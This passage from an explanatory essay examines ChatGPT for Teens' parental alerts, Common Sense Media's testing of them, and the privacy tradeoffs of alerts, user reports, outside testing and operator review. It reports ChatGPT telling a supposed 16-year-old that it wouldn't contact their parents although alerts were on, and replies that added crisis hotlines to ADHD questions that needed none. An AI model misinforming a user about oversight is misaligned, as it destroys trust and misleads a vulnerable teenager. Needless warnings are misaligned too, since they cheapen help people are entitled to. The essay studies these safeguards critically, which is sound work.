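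The suspension ended FoloToy's access to OpenAI's models but couldn't make the bear safe. Once FoloToy changed suppliers, OpenAI would no longer receive the conversations, and any monitoring by a supplier would be up to the new one.

### From a conversation to an alert

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with extra safeguards and study features for users aged 13 to 17. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI automatically places people in this version if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. If the teenager agrees, a parent can link an account to the teenager's and may then receive an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger.

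OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes software that looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, says that trained human reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before OpenAI sends an alert. Alerts about violence may follow a different process. An alert briefly describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation.

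Human review delays the alert to parents, but it can prevent a frightening false alarm. Without it, a student researching an essay on suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* might come home to parents who believe their child is suicidal. OpenAI accepts that some false alarms will remain and considers them better than staying silent.

Speech gets less protection than typing in at least one respect. OpenAI has begun notifying some parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends a teenager's account because of serious concerns about violence. According to its help page, voice conversations can't trigger these actions, so parents wouldn't be notified of a spoken threat even if the same threat could trigger a notice when typed. Alerts about disordered eating apply only to ChatGPT's "Chat" mode, which may also exclude voice. The page lists no such limit for alerts about self-harm. Voice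 is on by default for linked teenagers, though a parent can turn it off.

### Explicit conversations without an alert

Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about technology, tested the new version through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after it. Each prompt is a single message, and some conversations contained more than 150 of them. The testers didn't use voice mode, so the results may not apply to spoken conversations.

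To find out what triggers an alert, they created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They posed as four fictional teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit statements, such as a request for a plan to "end it". No parent account received an alert.

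Alerts did arrive on two other accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, which the testers had used for weeks. On the account from before the launch, they sent 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to call for crisis support. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. On the account from after the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts, including 251 that called for crisis support. The parent again received two alerts, but both came within OpenAI's target of one hour after testing on those subjects.

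A parent doesn't need 251 alerts, but OpenAI didn't repeat either of the later ones even though the testers kept discussing the same dangers. The alerts also omitted the time of the conversation, so a parent who received one on Friday couldn't tell whether it was about something the child had typed that evening or earlier in the week.

The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that ChatGPT's alerts seem to depend on an account's history more than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a first crisis without triggering an alert. By contrast, the institute said, similar disclosures to AI mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

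OpenAI gave the institute a simpler explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It later added the delay to its help page. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's view that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended too early. The institute checked and kept its conclusion, having found that some accounts had been linked for three hours and others hadn't.

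The published results can't settle this, because the accounts that produced alerts had both a longer history and more time to finish linking. The sample is also small. If the institute used 13 new accounts and all of them could send alerts, getting none would still be compatible with a system that catches up to about 21 percent of such conversations. If only six could, the figure rises to 39 percent, and either rate would be poor for conversations this explicit.

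A better test would link 40 accounts and wait two days. One group of 20 would then discuss homework for a week while the other discussed distressing subjects, and all 40 would then send the same explicit message. Alerts from only the second group would be good evidence for the institute's explanation, while alerts from both would make OpenAI's look much stronger.

Even if OpenAI is right, the delay means that a worried parent who links the accounts at nine in the evening may get no warning about a conversation at ten. The launch announcement also promised alerts about eating disorders, but OpenAI didn't activate them until 10 September, more than three weeks later.

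A teenager who registers as an adult may never receive these protections. Testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged that one user was 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to show that the prediction never works. Even so, a week is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full protections.

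Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, despite ties to OpenAI that could have made it lenient. OpenAI and other technology companies help fund the group, which had also advised OpenAI on its parental controls. The institute showed OpenAI a draft and made some corrections before publishing.

### When telling a parent does harm

One of the institute's invented teenagers was Amara, a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, an abusive father and no living mother. In another prompt, a tester wrote that the user's father would kill them if ChatGPT contacted him. For a real child in that position, even an alert that worked perfectly could be dangerous. Leaving out the transcript protects some of the child's privacy, but a violent parent may hurt the child after learning only the subject of the conversation.

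Reviewers might decide not to contact a parent if they read about abuse, but OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what they do then. OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian. Adults can use a feature called Trusted Contact to choose who hears about a serious suicide risk. With a similar feature, teenagers could name an aunt or a school counselor, though some would choose a friend who was no better equipped to help.

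In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that parental controls accommodate differences between families much better than bans do. This is a good argument for controls such as quiet hours. Alerts are a harder case because OpenAI has to decide whether to send one, usually without knowing how the parent will react.

Alerts may also discourage teenagers from asking for help. Suppose 100 teenagers would tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts if they were sure nobody else would find out. Without alerts, all 100 confide in it and no parent hears. Now suppose OpenAI introduces alerts that catch 40 percent of these conversations, and 25 teenagers decide to say nothing. The other 75 still confide, and 30 parents get a warning. Some of those warnings could save a life, but the 25 who stay silent lose whatever help ChatGPT would have offered,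 though they might talk to a person instead.

These numbers are invented. The institute's tests couldn't supply real ones because they used invented teenagers, who wouldn't keep quiet for fear of an alert as real ones might. OpenAI could check whether crisis conversations become less common after accounts are linked. It would need to interpret a fall carefully, since teenagers might have stopped confiding, moved to another chatbot or started getting help from their parents.

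Honesty about the alerts matters too. During one test, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, although alerts were on for that account. If an alert had followed, a real teenager could reasonably have felt betrayed and might not have trusted the next offer of help. A clear warning about alerts might discourage some disclosures, but it would let teenagers decide what to reveal.

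For a teenager who can't trust a parent, ChatGPT's reply may be the only help available. Both before and after the launch, the institute ran 201 prompts that called for crisis support. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. About a quarter of the later replies offered neither a hotline nor any professional or medical resource. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during those weeks, so the new teenage settings may not have caused the drop.

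OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. Both claims could be true. If more teenagers talked about a crisis, the total number of displays could rise even as the share of crisis replies that included a hotline fell.

Too many warnings can also be a problem. Psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. Teenagers who see a hotline number whenever they mention trouble concentrating may stop reading it. Parents could also start ignoring alerts if most were mistaken.

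### Four ways to find out

| | What it can detect | How late it arrives | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to a parent | Danger that software flags and a reviewer confirms, on linked accounts | In the institute's tests, from under an hour to three days, or never | Reviewers learn about the case and the parent learns the subject |
| Report by the user | Harm that the user recognizes and is willing to reveal | Whenever the user decides, or never | Low, because the user chooses what to report |
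| Outside testing | Unsafe replies to invented users | Usually weeks or months after a launch | Almost none for real users |
| Review by the operator | Patterns across real conversations | Seconds for software, longer for people | High, because it covers people who have done nothing wrong |

User reports intrude least on privacy but work poorly in these cases. OpenAI lets users report a reply by tapping a thumbs-down symbol and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". A small child talking to a toy bear has no message to tap. A teenager who wants help hiding an eating disorder might see a harmful answer as what they asked for. Even game players who know someone has abused them usually don't report it.

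Safety alerts can work even when the teenager doesn't recognize the danger, but only if a parent's account is linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Teenagers can also unlink their accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, although OpenAI notifies the parent of the unlinking.

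Parents could instead read everything, as Curio allows. Its transcripts could reveal a slow drift toward an unsuitable subject if a parent read past the first few pages. But Curio stores the transcripts for 90 days unless a parent deletes them. Its toy also listens whenever it is on, so the transcripts may include visitors who never agreed to take part. A child's words to a toy deserve at least as much care as the Alexa recordings that got Amazon into trouble. PIRG could find no published details from FoloToy about what data Kumma collected or how long the data was kept.

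Outside testers can ask about subjects that a real child would be too embarrassed to report, and they can keep talking for an hour without putting a child at risk. But their findings usually come after a product is released. The institute published its findings seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens launched, and PIRG tested a bear that was already on sale. Testers also can't tell how many children heard something similar. To test spoken AI properly, they would need to talk to it, which costs much more than typing 4,000 prompts.

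The operator can see more than anyone else, because its software can check both sides of every conversation. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries", short notes that record warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones. These could help when someone mentions self-harm on Monday and asks an apparently innocent question about medicine on Thursday.

Such notes need protection when users take back what they said. One tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. A teenager should be able to take back a joke, but someone in a real crisis may also deny it out of fear.

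The loss of privacy can extend beyond the company. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company investigates possible cases of serious harm in more detail and notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. This could prevent an attack, but it could also lead police to visit a teenager because of something they told an AI in private.

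Outsiders also find it hard to trust an operator's review, since the operator may find evidence against its own product. Outside testers can help by checking whether planted conversations produce the promised response. OpenAI could settle much of its dispute with the institute by releasing its internal records for the new test accounts. The records would show whether the software flagged each conversation, whether a reviewer rejected it, and whether the accounts had finished linking. No real teenager would lose any privacy, because testers wrote every message.
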